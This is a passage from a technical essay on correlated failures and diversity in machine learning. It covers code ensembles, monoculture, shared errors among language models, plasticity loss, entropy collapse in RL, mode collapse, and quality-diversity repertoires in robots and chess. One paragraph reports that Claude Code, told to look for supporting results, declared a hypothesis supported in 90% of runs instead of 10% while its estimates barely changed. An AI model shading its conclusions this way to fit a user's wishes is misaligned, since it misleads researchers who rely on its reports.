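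Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 problems, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of a problem's T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more than that. On inputs at the limits a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size, 72% of pairs did.

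Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 among five. Voting achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed with three programs, and 44% with five. When all the programs came from one model, it achieved only 27% and 24%. Using different programming languages helped slightly, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

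The groups drawn from one model were still more reliable in absolute terms. Votes among five programs from the same model reached 0.94, compared with 0.91 for groups that mixed models. This may be because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, and so supplied more of the single-model groups. Reliability also depends on how good each program is, so five excellent programs can be a better choice than five mediocre ones even if their mistakes are more closely related.

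### One learner and one dataset

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether separate learners are needed. One of their examples is a person who applies for a loan at several banks, each with its own approval model. They ask whether one learner with one dataset can produce k accurate models that rarely all reject the same qualified applicant.

The benchmark is k models trained on k independent datasets. If a model trained on one such dataset wrongly rejects a particular applicant with probability q, all k reject them with probability q^k. Whether models trained on a single dataset can match this rate depends on where the mistakes come from.

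Some mistakes come from randomness inside the learner. Training often starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Suppose that for any dataset, 10% of runs produce a model that rejects our applicant. If five banks each do a fresh run on the same dataset, all five will reject the applicant once in 100,000 times, the same rate as if they had trained on separate data.

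Other mistakes come from the data. Suppose instead that 10% of datasets are so unrepresentative that every run on them rejects the applicant. A single run still fails 10% of the time, but now five runs on the same dataset also fail together 10% of the time. An observer who measures only one model's accuracy can't tell these cases apart.

Cohen and colleagues prove that rerunning helps if the learner is replicable. A replicable learner usually produces the same model from two different samples of data if it uses the same random numbers both times. Since changing the data rarely changes the model, the learner's mistakes must depend mostly on the random numbers, and each run draws new ones. The chance that all the models fail therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, at a rate that depends on q and on how replicable the learner is. Replicability is a stronger property than the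 method needs, so they recommend the method only to people who want a replicable learner anyway.

When the models fail because of the data, the learner generally needs more data. Let γ be the highest acceptable chance that all k models fail on a particular person, and let n be the number of examples that ordinary accuracy requires. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the learner needs at least t × n examples, where t is of order log(1/γ).

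They explain the bound with a small group of qualified people who may be absent from the data. If the group makes up a fraction p of the population, a sample of tn people contains none of them with probability

(1 − p)^(tn).

Suppose the group is 1% of the population and n is 100. The sample misses the whole group with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. When it does, all k models may reject every member, because nothing in the data distinguishes the group from people who are not qualified. A model that is accurate overall can accept only a few kinds of people it has never seen, so even if the k models make different guesses, they are likely to miss the group. Each tenfold reduction in the chance that the sample misses the group takes about 230 more examples, so one in a thousand takes about 690 examples and one in a million about 1,375.

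By the same arithmetic, if five banks each have 100 examples of their own, the chance that none of the five datasets includes anyone from the group is (0.99^100)^5. This equals 0.99^500, the chance that one learner with all 500 examples sees nobody from the group. Separate banks therefore have an advantage over five models trained on the same 100 examples, but not over a single learner that has all their data. Pooling may even be better for the applicant, because one example from the group can then inform all five models instead of only one.

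Splitting a dataset can still help when the aim is to reduce joint failures on average, rather than for one particular person. Cohen and colleagues apply an earlier result to a learner that trains one model on each half of its data. The average chance that both models are wrong is at most of order d/n, where d measures how flexible the models are and n is the number of training examples. The standard lower bound for one model trained on all the data is larger by a factor of about log(n/d). This comparison assumes that some model of the permitted type is always right, which real lenders can't count on.

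### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Companies that build language models train them on overlapping data, so their models may share blind spots. In 2025, Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. Gradient Institute reports that when two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

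Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Nogueira and colleagues found something closer to the opposite for programs, where the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. These results need not conflict, since programs and multiple-choice answers go wrong in different ways, but they make it risky to generalise from one kind of task to another.

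*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports that different language models often give similar responses even to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. This matters if the purpose of asking several models is to collect ideas, but it is a different problem from shared error, since two similar poems can both be good.

The similarity doesn't extend to every task. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 teams of human researchers had already studied. Each agent analysed the data twenty times, with no memory of earlier runs. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models. Repeated runs of one agent can therefore produce a wide range of methods.

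But a single instruction still swayed Claude Code's conclusions across runs that used different methods. When the researchers told it to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the numerical estimates hardly changed. Checking only whether the runs used different methods would not have revealed this shared influence.

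Researchers also disagree about how to measure similarity. A simple test compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracy. If each is right 80% of the time, the chance rate is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A higher rate seems to show that the models are related.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that this ignores the difficulty of the questions. Suppose both models always answer half of the questions correctly and have a 60% chance on each of the others. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they agree on 76% of questions, even if their results on any given question are independent. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect, and Jo and colleagues don't think it should count as evidence that the models are unusually alike.

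A reanalysis covered two large collections of test results, one with 72 language models and one with 451. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Allowing for difficulty removed much of the apparent excess agreement between models, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Their second experiment shows a danger in this correction. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the affected questions look hard, so it doesn't seem suspicious that all the models miss them. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but the similarity among those models became visible when they added other companies' models, which got different questions wrong. They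 found the same pattern with simpler programs that predict people's incomes.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They could not tell whether the 72 models were independent once difficulty was taken into account, or so alike that the method couldn't detect their similarity.

This dispute matters little to a user who wants to know how often five models will all be wrong. Knight and Leveson made the same point about programs: when they fail on the same input, the reason makes no difference in use. The reason does matter to someone trying to reduce the overlap. If the models share a gap in their training data, a model trained on other data may help. If the question is hard for every available model, another model probably won't help, though a person or a calculator might answer it easily.

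### Judging independence in advance

The third view gives designers a criterion, but independence is hard to verify when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million runs on average, so checking this takes hundreds of millions of runs. Anyone who can run that many tests can measure the joint failure rate directly and doesn't need the assumption.

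Organisations tend to rely on substitutes for measuring independence. Ghanem notes that a widely used standard for checking software defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms. Two companies can be separate in all three respects and still use the same language model. He proposes planting known flaws for the checker to find, then comparing how often it misses those with how often it misses the builder's own flaws. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws and 30% of the builder's, the checker and the builder share weaknesses. He recommends repeating the test whenever either model changes.

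Ghanem also argues that the checker need not be another language model or a person. It can be a program that checks code by fixed rules, or a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Neither inherits gaps from a model's training data, although each covers only certain kinds of flaw.

A test with planted flaws covers only the kinds of flaw its designers thought of. After an unforeseen change, agents that had failed independently for years may turn out to share a weakness. When people can't list the possible failures in advance, separate data and methods give some reason to expect that the agents won't all fail together, but they don't provide a way to calculate how often they will.

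## Does training on one objective erase a learner's alternatives?

A single learner can hedge only if its training leaves its alternatives intact. But further training can make a neural network forget a skill, lose the ability to learn new ones, or almost always give the same answer when several would work.

### Forgetting an old skill

A network keeps all its skills in the same parameters, so an update that improves one skill can ruin another. For example, a toy model with two parameters, v and w, might answer question A with v + w and question B with v. The right answer to A is 2, and the model has learned it by setting both parameters to 1. It then trains only on B, where the right answer is 3. Training raises v to 3 but leaves w at 1, because w has no effect on B, so the model now answers A with 4 instead of 2.

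The model could answer both questions correctly with v = 3 and w = −1, but training on B alone never changes w. If the trainers mix in some examples of A, a remedy called replay, the errors on A change w too, and the model converges to values that work for both questions.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that has forgotten a skill can usually relearn it. Loss of plasticity is a bigger obstacle to recovery, because the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

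*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can lose its ability to learn new tasks as training continues. The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of thousands of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of image apart. A 2023 version of the paper reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network. Forgetting can't explain the fall, because the 77% is the network's accuracy on the task it had just practised. The decline occurred with many network designs and training methods.

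A network can lose plasticity when its units stop responding. Many networks use units that output zero unless their input is positive. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every image, the unit always outputs zero. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the error, and the parameters feeding that unit no longer have any effect, so they stop changing.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, modifies ordinary training by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the less-used units to random values. They found that only methods that keep adding variety in this way maintained plasticity indefinitely, although a penalty on large parameters also helped considerably. They concluded that neural networks do not inherently lose plasticity. The remedy works inside one network, so it counts against the claim that only separate agents can keep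 a system adaptable.

But resetting little-used units might make forgetting worse. A unit that matters only for a task the network hasn't done recently will look little used, and resetting it could erase the skill.

Researchers are still working out why plasticity declines. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined programs that learn only from their current behaviour, a setting that had been studied less. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, linked the decline to the shape of the error at the start of a new task. Before a network loses plasticity, the error stops curving in most of the directions its parameters could move, and gradient descent becomes ineffective.

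These experiments don't show whether large language models lose plasticity, because such models train in a few long stages rather than on thousands of short tasks. They can still learn after the first stage, and narrowing is a more immediate problem for them.

### How rewards concentrate probability

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They may then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This training makes correct answers more likely, but it doesn't affect all correct answers equally.

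Suppose a model gives answer A to a problem 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. A and B are correct solutions by different methods, and C is wrong. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.7. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.3 and C has an advantage of −0.7.

The model has a score for each answer, and the answer's probability is proportional to e^score. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analyse this idealised case. A standard training step changes each score by

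η × probability × advantage,

where η is the step size. With η = 1, A's score rises by 0.18, B's rises by 0.03 and C's falls by 0.21. The new probabilities are about 67% for A, 9.7% for B and 23% for C. B has become less likely although it is correct, because the step strengthened the more common answer more. Every further step widens the ratio between A and B for as long as C remains.

Sampling adds to the problem because it often misses rare answers. Cui and colleagues drew eight answers per problem, so an answer with a 1% probability would be missing from 92% of these sets and earn no reward. A rare answer that appears and does better than average tends to make the model's behaviour more varied, but during training the likely answers were usually better.

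Cui and colleagues measured variety by entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is choosing evenly between two options. They trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The score R and the entropy H closely followed

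R = b − a × e^H,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, the score is 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. The model then has no entropy left to trade for reward, so 50% is its ceiling. By fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of training, they predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

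The curve describes training runs in which nobody tried to preserve entropy, and Cui and colleagues don't claim it is universal. Researchers who used other models, or data that the model hadn't generated itself, saw different patterns. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts like those used in training than on other prompts. The models that lost the most entropy also had the least reliable confidence in their answers.

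### More attempts, fewer solutions

A model with less variety in its answers can have a higher average score and still solve fewer problems when it gets many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, an average of 16%. Reinforcement learning then raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero, for an average of 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, both models almost certainly solve the first, but the base model has a 92% chance of solving the second and the trained model has no chance.

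Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters had a success rate on the Minerva mathematics problems about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart. As training went on, success on the first attempt rose while success within 256 attempts fell.

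A model can guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

The base model's advantage is useful only to someone who can pick out the one correct answer among 128, so most users would prefer the trained model. But a developer who wants a reserve of methods for new kinds of problem has reason to worry, because the trained model produced little that the base model could not.

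Cui and colleagues partly agree, but they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the problems come in a suitable order. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and better exploration might also achieve this. They also found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by training on a stronger model's solutions, which suggests that the narrowed models lack varied examples more than the capacity to learn.

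### Deleted or only unlikely

Narrowing also affects jokes and stories, where no program can check the answer. Developers often train models on human judgements of which response is better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. In 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical response, as measured by a base model, more helpful.

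Let α be the strength of this preference and β the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its base version. Among equally good responses, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

(base probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ = 5, the trained model tells them 92%, 7% and 1% of the time. All three jokes remain possible, and raising the new probabilities to the power of 1/5 and rescaling them recovers the old ones.

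Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the variety with a prompt that asked for several responses and the probability of each. When they asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", one model kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished. With the new prompt, the same model wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a disc jockey collapsing at his turntables.

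They also followed one model through its training and measured how much its poems differed in meaning. With a direct request, the diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. With the new prompt, it stayed at around 30%. The fully trained model could therefore still produce about two thirds of the base model's diversity with the new prompt, but it produced less than a quarter with a direct request.

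In this test, diversity fell more before the model had seen any preferences than after. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, cites work by Liu in which training on examples preserved diversity and training on preferences reduced it. The results may differ partly because of the examples used. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

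It is also unclear whether asking for probabilities matters. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With 100 answers from GPT-4o to simple questions, one version of the prompt covered 87% of the possible answers when it asked for probabilities and 93% when it didn't. In Zhang and colleagues' own study, people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, requests for a list 2.93 and requests for a list with probabilities 3.01. Asking for a list accounted for nearly all of that gain, though the probabilities seemed to add more for poems and stories.

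A learner's alternatives can survive training on one objective. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that a model may be able to describe how varied its answers should be and still fail to vary them. An ordinary program can get around this by drawing at random from the model's list of possible answers.

The evidence is weaker for unusual ways of solving hard problems, since a new prompt that brings back varied jokes may not bring back a lost method of proof. A prompt also helps only if somebody thinks to use it. For a model that learns by trial and error, a very unlikely method is almost as useless as a deleted one. If the model makes eight attempts per visit to a problem, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using the method, the method will appear about once in 125,000 visits.

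### Copies trained on separate data

The first view predicts that separately trained copies of a model should keep alternatives that a single model loses. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that learn from their own answers. Three copies of a language model proposed solutions, and three more acted as critics. They worked on 500 problems from the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, without seeing the correct answers.

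The first three copies, the proposers, each answered a problem. The critics then revised the answers after reading a summary of what the other copies had written. The majority's final answer counted as correct. Each proposer trained on its own answers that matched the majority. Each critic trained on its own exchanges that ended with the majority answer, including some that had started with a wrong one. The researchers then tested the group on 500 other problems.

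The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after one round of training. The last three columns all use debate between copies.

| Model | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, debate | One trained model, debate | Separately trained copies, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-3 | 46.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

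Debate between copies of a single trained model brought Phi-3's score to 56.8%, so most of its improvement did not require separate training. Each of these scores has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance for any one model, but the separately trained copies did better in all four cases.

The difference grew with further training. Over five rounds, the separate copies of Phi-3 improved from 58.8% to 66.0%, and the Mistral copies from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single model did best after one round and then got worse. Its answers became more alike, while the group's stayed varied.

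Subramaniam and colleagues trained six copies of the model without giving the single model they compared them with the same total computing power. They acknowledge that their method takes substantially more computing power to train and run. More rounds of the same training would not have helped the single model, since it was already getting worse. But they didn't test whether a larger model, or one trained on more varied problems, could have used the extra computing power better.

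The separate copies started from the same parameters, worked on the same problems and used the same majority vote, but differed in their later parameters, training answers and roles. The roles seem to have mattered most in the first round. Without trained critics, the separately trained proposers scored 56.6% with Phi-3, 19.0% with Mistral, 50.5% with LLaMA-3 and 50.8% with GPT-3.5. All four scores are lower than the single trained model's, some only slightly and others clearly.

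Copies of LLaMA-3 that differed only in their labels and role descriptions scored 50.8%, about the same as ordinary debate and below the separately trained copies. The single trained model didn't match the separately trained copies either, even when its answers were made more random. But no test trained several copies on one shared pool of answers, so we can't tell whether the copies needed separate data or only separate parameters and roles.

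Subramaniam and colleagues explain the variety with a model of three copies that start out equally good at three topics. A copy that by chance gets more answers right in one topic trains more on that topic and improves at it further. Each copy therefore narrows to one topic, and the group stays varied only if the copies narrow to different ones. If each picks a topic at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one topic has no specialist. A coordinator could assign one copy to each topic.

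The majority vote is another shared weakness, because when most copies make the same mistake, all of them train on it as the correct answer.

The researchers also tried a mild change of conditions, training Mistral on MATH and testing it on school word problems. The separate copies did better than rival methods trained on word problems. This suggests the improvement carries over to related tasks, but the experiment doesn't test recovery after a change that makes the old methods useless.

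### Remedies inside one learner

The most direct remedy for narrowing is an entropy bonus, a reward for uncertainty like the one that gave the puck program its spare routes. It worked less well for language models. Cui and colleagues found that small bonuses had little effect and a large one made entropy rise uncontrollably. A bonus in between kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. A penalty for moving away from the base model also kept entropy stable, but it lowered the scores.

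They had more success by targeting the few pieces of text that caused most of the narrowing. These were choices that already had a high probability and also had high advantages, meaning they earned more reward than expected. The top 0.02% had an effect almost 2,000 times the average. One method, KL-Cov, penalised changes to the probabilities of these choices only. Across seven mathematics tests, it raised the average score from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion. The gains show that a single learner can keep exploring for longer, though average accuracy doesn't measure whether it also recovered the rare solutions that Yue and colleagues looked for.

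Later methods also work within one model. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to each choice's advantage. *PRISM* (2026) lets trainers call up different correct solutions, which kept answers varied during training in mathematics and coding. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) deliberately builds a repertoire, using special inputs to select different kinds of answer. Answers can also be too varied, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents further training as a remedy for both too little variety and too much.

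An entropy bonus can't bring back a skill that other training has overwritten. Replay can protect a skill from being overwritten, provided the trainers still have suitable examples and use part of each round to train on them. In reinforcement learning, they could also save rare correct solutions and train on them again, so that the model doesn't have to rediscover them by chance. Both kinds of replay protect only the skills for which someone has saved examples.

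Developers can avoid that choice by storing a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters at one point in training. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the copy takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Later training can't change it, so a developer can use a stored base model for wide searches and the trained model for everyday questions.

The stored copy has separate parameters but the same owner, so it provides one of the benefits of separate agents without an independent decision-maker. It also stops learning once it is saved. To use it after conditions change, somebody has to notice the change, choose the right checkpoint and supply what the model has missed.

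## Can one system hold a repertoire and use it when conditions change?

A repertoire is a set of different working policies that one system holds at once, so it can switch when its usual policy fails. A checkpoint saves just one earlier version of a learner. To build a repertoire, a program has to keep more than the best policy its search finds. Researchers call this quality-diversity search because it looks for policies that are both good and different.

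### Keeping the best of every kind

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an early method called MAP-Elites. Suppose an engineer wants designs for walking robots. She chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and some features that vary between designs, such as height and weight. Dividing height and weight into ten ranges each gives a grid of 100 cells.

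The program starts with random designs. It simulates each one, measures its speed, height and weight, and puts it in the cell for its height and weight. If two designs belong in the same cell, only the faster one stays. The program then picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the design in it, and simulates the copy. The copy may belong in a different cell if its height or weight has changed. It stays if its cell is empty or holds a slower design. The program repeats this step until it runs out of time or has filled enough of the map.

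The search therefore keeps a tall, heavy robot until it finds a faster one of similar height and weight, even if small, light robots are much faster. The cells separate designs as streams separate salmon, so each design competes only with similar ones. But a single program runs the whole search, and we can describe its aim as maximising a single score, the total performance of the designs in all the cells. A second copy of the fastest robot adds nothing to that total. Optimising one score can therefore preserve alternatives if the score includes their performance.

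Sharing a map also improves the designs, because an altered copy of a light robot may be the best heavy one. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Unlike free migration among the *E. coli*, this sharing doesn't reduce variety, because a new design can replace only the one in its own cell.

### A damaged robot finds a new gait

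Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a map of this kind. They described each gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values per leg, the map had 5^6, or 15,625, cells. They filled about 13,000 of them by simulating millions of gaits on an undamaged robot.

In separate tests, they then damaged the real robot by shortening a leg, cutting power to a leg, or removing one or two legs. A standard hand-designed gait had moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but it moved the damaged robot at only 0.03 to 0.05.

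When the robot's speed dropped, its program picked a promising gait from the map, tried it, and measured its speed with an onboard camera. The program then revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on the missing leg failed, the program lowered its estimates for other gaits that used the leg similarly. It stopped searching when it found a gait faster than 90% of the highest speed it still predicted for any gait.

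The robot typically recovered after eight trials, in about a minute, and reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second. The slowest recoveries took 16 trials or more. The same approach helped a robotic arm cope with 14 different faults, usually in less than 30 seconds.

The stored map mattered more than the trial-and-error method. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers, and when Cully and colleagues applied a standard version of the method directly to those numbers, it found no gait that worked. Nobody had told the robot which leg was damaged or prepared a gait for that injury, but the map contained gaits that barely used that leg because the researchers had chosen to vary leg use.

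This kind of recovery depends on some of the intact robot's good policies still working after the damage. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), that is true mainly of complex machines, such as robots with many legs. A two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel may have no useful policy in its map.

### Rewarding good policies for being different

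Kumar and colleagues built a repertoire without a map. Their method, structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, trains one network to follow several policies, and an extra input z selects which one is active. In each situation s, the reward is

task reward + α × [log q(z | s) − log p(z)],

but the second part counts only while the policy's total task reward is within ε of the best known. The setting α controls how much variety is worth. With five equally likely policies, p(z) is 0.2. A second network looks at the situation and estimates which policy led there, and q(z | s) is the probability it gives to the right one.

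If the policies all visit the same situations, the second network can do no better than chance, so q is 0.2 and the bonus is zero. If one policy visits distinctive situations and q rises to 0.9, its bonus is α × log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5α. Each policy therefore gets a larger bonus for visiting situations that the others don't.

The ε condition stops the policies from earning the bonus by failing in five different ways. In the experiments, a method that rewarded only variety occasionally solved the task. A method that added the two rewards without the condition was less consistently robust, although it did better on one robot when motors failed.

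Kumar and colleagues also identified the changes such a repertoire should cover. In each, the policy that is best after the change scored within ε of the best policy before it, and leads to the same course of events in both environments. They prove that every policy within ε of the best in the original environment is the best one for some change of this kind, and that no such change requires a policy outside that group. A learner that held the whole group would therefore be ready for all of these changes.

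Suppose three paths through a forest take 10, 11 and 15 minutes, and ε is 2 minutes. If a fallen tree blocks the shortest path, the group still contains the 11-minute path. If trees block both short paths, the theory gives no guarantee, because training gave no bonus for keeping the 15-minute path. There is also no guarantee if ice covers the ground, because the same steps then lead somewhere else. A larger ε would cover longer detours, but a network that can hold only five policies might then fill up with poor ones.

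In tests on three simulated robots with all three kinds of disturbance, the method was at least as robust as ordinary training, whether the ordinary network had one policy or five. Scores from one robot, where numbers closer to zero are better, show how the repertoire helped. The policy that scored best in training, at −72, fell to −424 when a moderate force hit a joint, while another policy scored −223. Under a stronger force, the policy that had done worst in training scored best, at −284, while the first policy scored −670. Under the strongest force, all five policies scored below −1,200, so switching no longer helped.

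### Letting a program choose what to vary

A person who fills a MAP-Elites grid has to guess which differences between policies will matter. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) automates that choice. The program records how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. It converts each record into a list of numbers, and policies that behave alike get similar lists. It then finds the few directions in which the lists differ most, giving more weight to better policies, and uses these directions as the dimensions of the grid. It recalculates the dimensions as the grid fills.

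Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested whether the resulting policies could cope with a change in a simulated two-legged robot's mass or in ground friction. For each method, they plotted the score of its best policy as the change grew and measured the area under the curve. The table also gives the best policy's score before any change, averaged over three training runs. Higher numbers are better.

| Method | Before the change | Area, changed mass | Area, changed friction |
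|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 239 | 296 | 1,430 |
| LSTM-Aurora | 251 | 272 | 1,226 |
| Aurora | 254 | 261 | 1,309 |
| DvD-ES | 196 | 114 | 1,204 |
| Structured maximum-entropy learning | 191 | 71 | 496 |
| Map with hand-chosen dimensions | 7 | 13 | 30 |

The two Aurora methods also learn the dimensions of their maps, and their results came close to AutoQD's. DvD-ES trains a small group of policies to perform well and behave differently from one another.

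The low areas in the last row are weak evidence that choosing the dimensions by hand reduces robustness, because that map's best policy hardly worked even before the change. The comparison with structured maximum-entropy learning is more informative, because its best policy started only a fifth below AutoQD's but ended up with a quarter of AutoQD's area when the mass changed. However, structured maximum-entropy learning and DvD-ES each held ten policies, while AutoQD's map had room for thousands, so some of AutoQD's advantage probably comes from having more policies to choose from.

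These scores also depend on somebody always picking the best policy. The average policy in AutoQD's map scored −33 before any change, compared with 182 for DvD-ES, and many of AutoQD's policies failed after conditions changed. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis expect this, since a varied collection needs only a few members that suit the new conditions, but the user still has to find those members.

### Several players in one network

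In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues put a team of chess players inside one network. They started from AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, but it fails to solve some puzzles that people can. A quickly trained version solved 12% of one set of hard puzzles and 4% of another. When the researchers let it practise from the puzzle positions, without showing it the answers, it solved 76% and 96%. The program could therefore learn to solve the puzzles, but its ordinary games had not prepared it for them.

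The team version, AZ_db, has ten players, and an extra input selects which one is active. One player tries only to win. The other nine also earn a reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate. This reward falls to zero when the difference reaches a set size and turns negative beyond it, so players don't abandon good chess to be unusual.

AZ_db trained on the same number of games as AlphaZero but split them among its players. Even so, its best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, enough to score about 54% of the points in a match. The players were also good at different openings, and choosing among them raised the advantage to 50 Elo points, or about 57%. AZ_db also did better than AlphaZero on the five puzzle sets used in the comparison.

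For every puzzle, each of the ten players searches for a move, and a rule then picks one player without knowing the solution. If all ten players are wrong, no rule can solve the puzzle. Picking the player that gives its position the highest value can fail because AlphaZero can value a drawn position as a win, so the player with the highest value may be the most mistaken. In most of the experiments, the researchers instead considered all players whose values were close to the highest and picked the one with the lowest value among them.

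In 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of only 2.5 different moves per position when each searched as deeply as it had in training, and 1.7 when they searched much further. Zahavy and colleagues also found that combining separate training runs solved more puzzles, for both AlphaZero and AZ_db. Putting the players in one network is therefore only one way to get this benefit.

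A shared network can also hold responses to different opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, rock is the best response to opponents who play rock half the time and scissors half the time, but a different mixture calls for a different response. In *NeuPL* (2022), Liu and colleagues train one network that takes the mixture of opponents as input and learns a good response to each mixture. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that sharing the network lets each policy benefit from what the others learn.

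A successor, Simplex-NeuPL, also trains against random mixtures of opponents, so that the network can respond to any combination of them. According to the survey, this makes it more robust. But a new kind of opponent may not resemble any combination of the old ones.

In chess, however, Zahavy and colleagues found no substantial gain from choosing each player's opponents in elaborate rather than simple ways. They suggest this is because a stronger chess player generally beats a weaker one, whereas in rock-paper-scissors every move loses to another.

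### Machines built from different parts

Each system so far has switched from one complete policy to another. Hein and Bongard (2026), in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, tested machines whose different parts all act at once. They designed 100 small simulated machines from point masses and springs, each with its own shape and neural controller. All 100 could move right on flat ground.

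They then joined the machines in pairs, using connectors made of five springs. They trained the connectors to keep each pair moving, while the machines' own controllers stayed fixed. Some connectors were weak and others stiff. Some were trained on pairs of clones and others on pairs of different machines.

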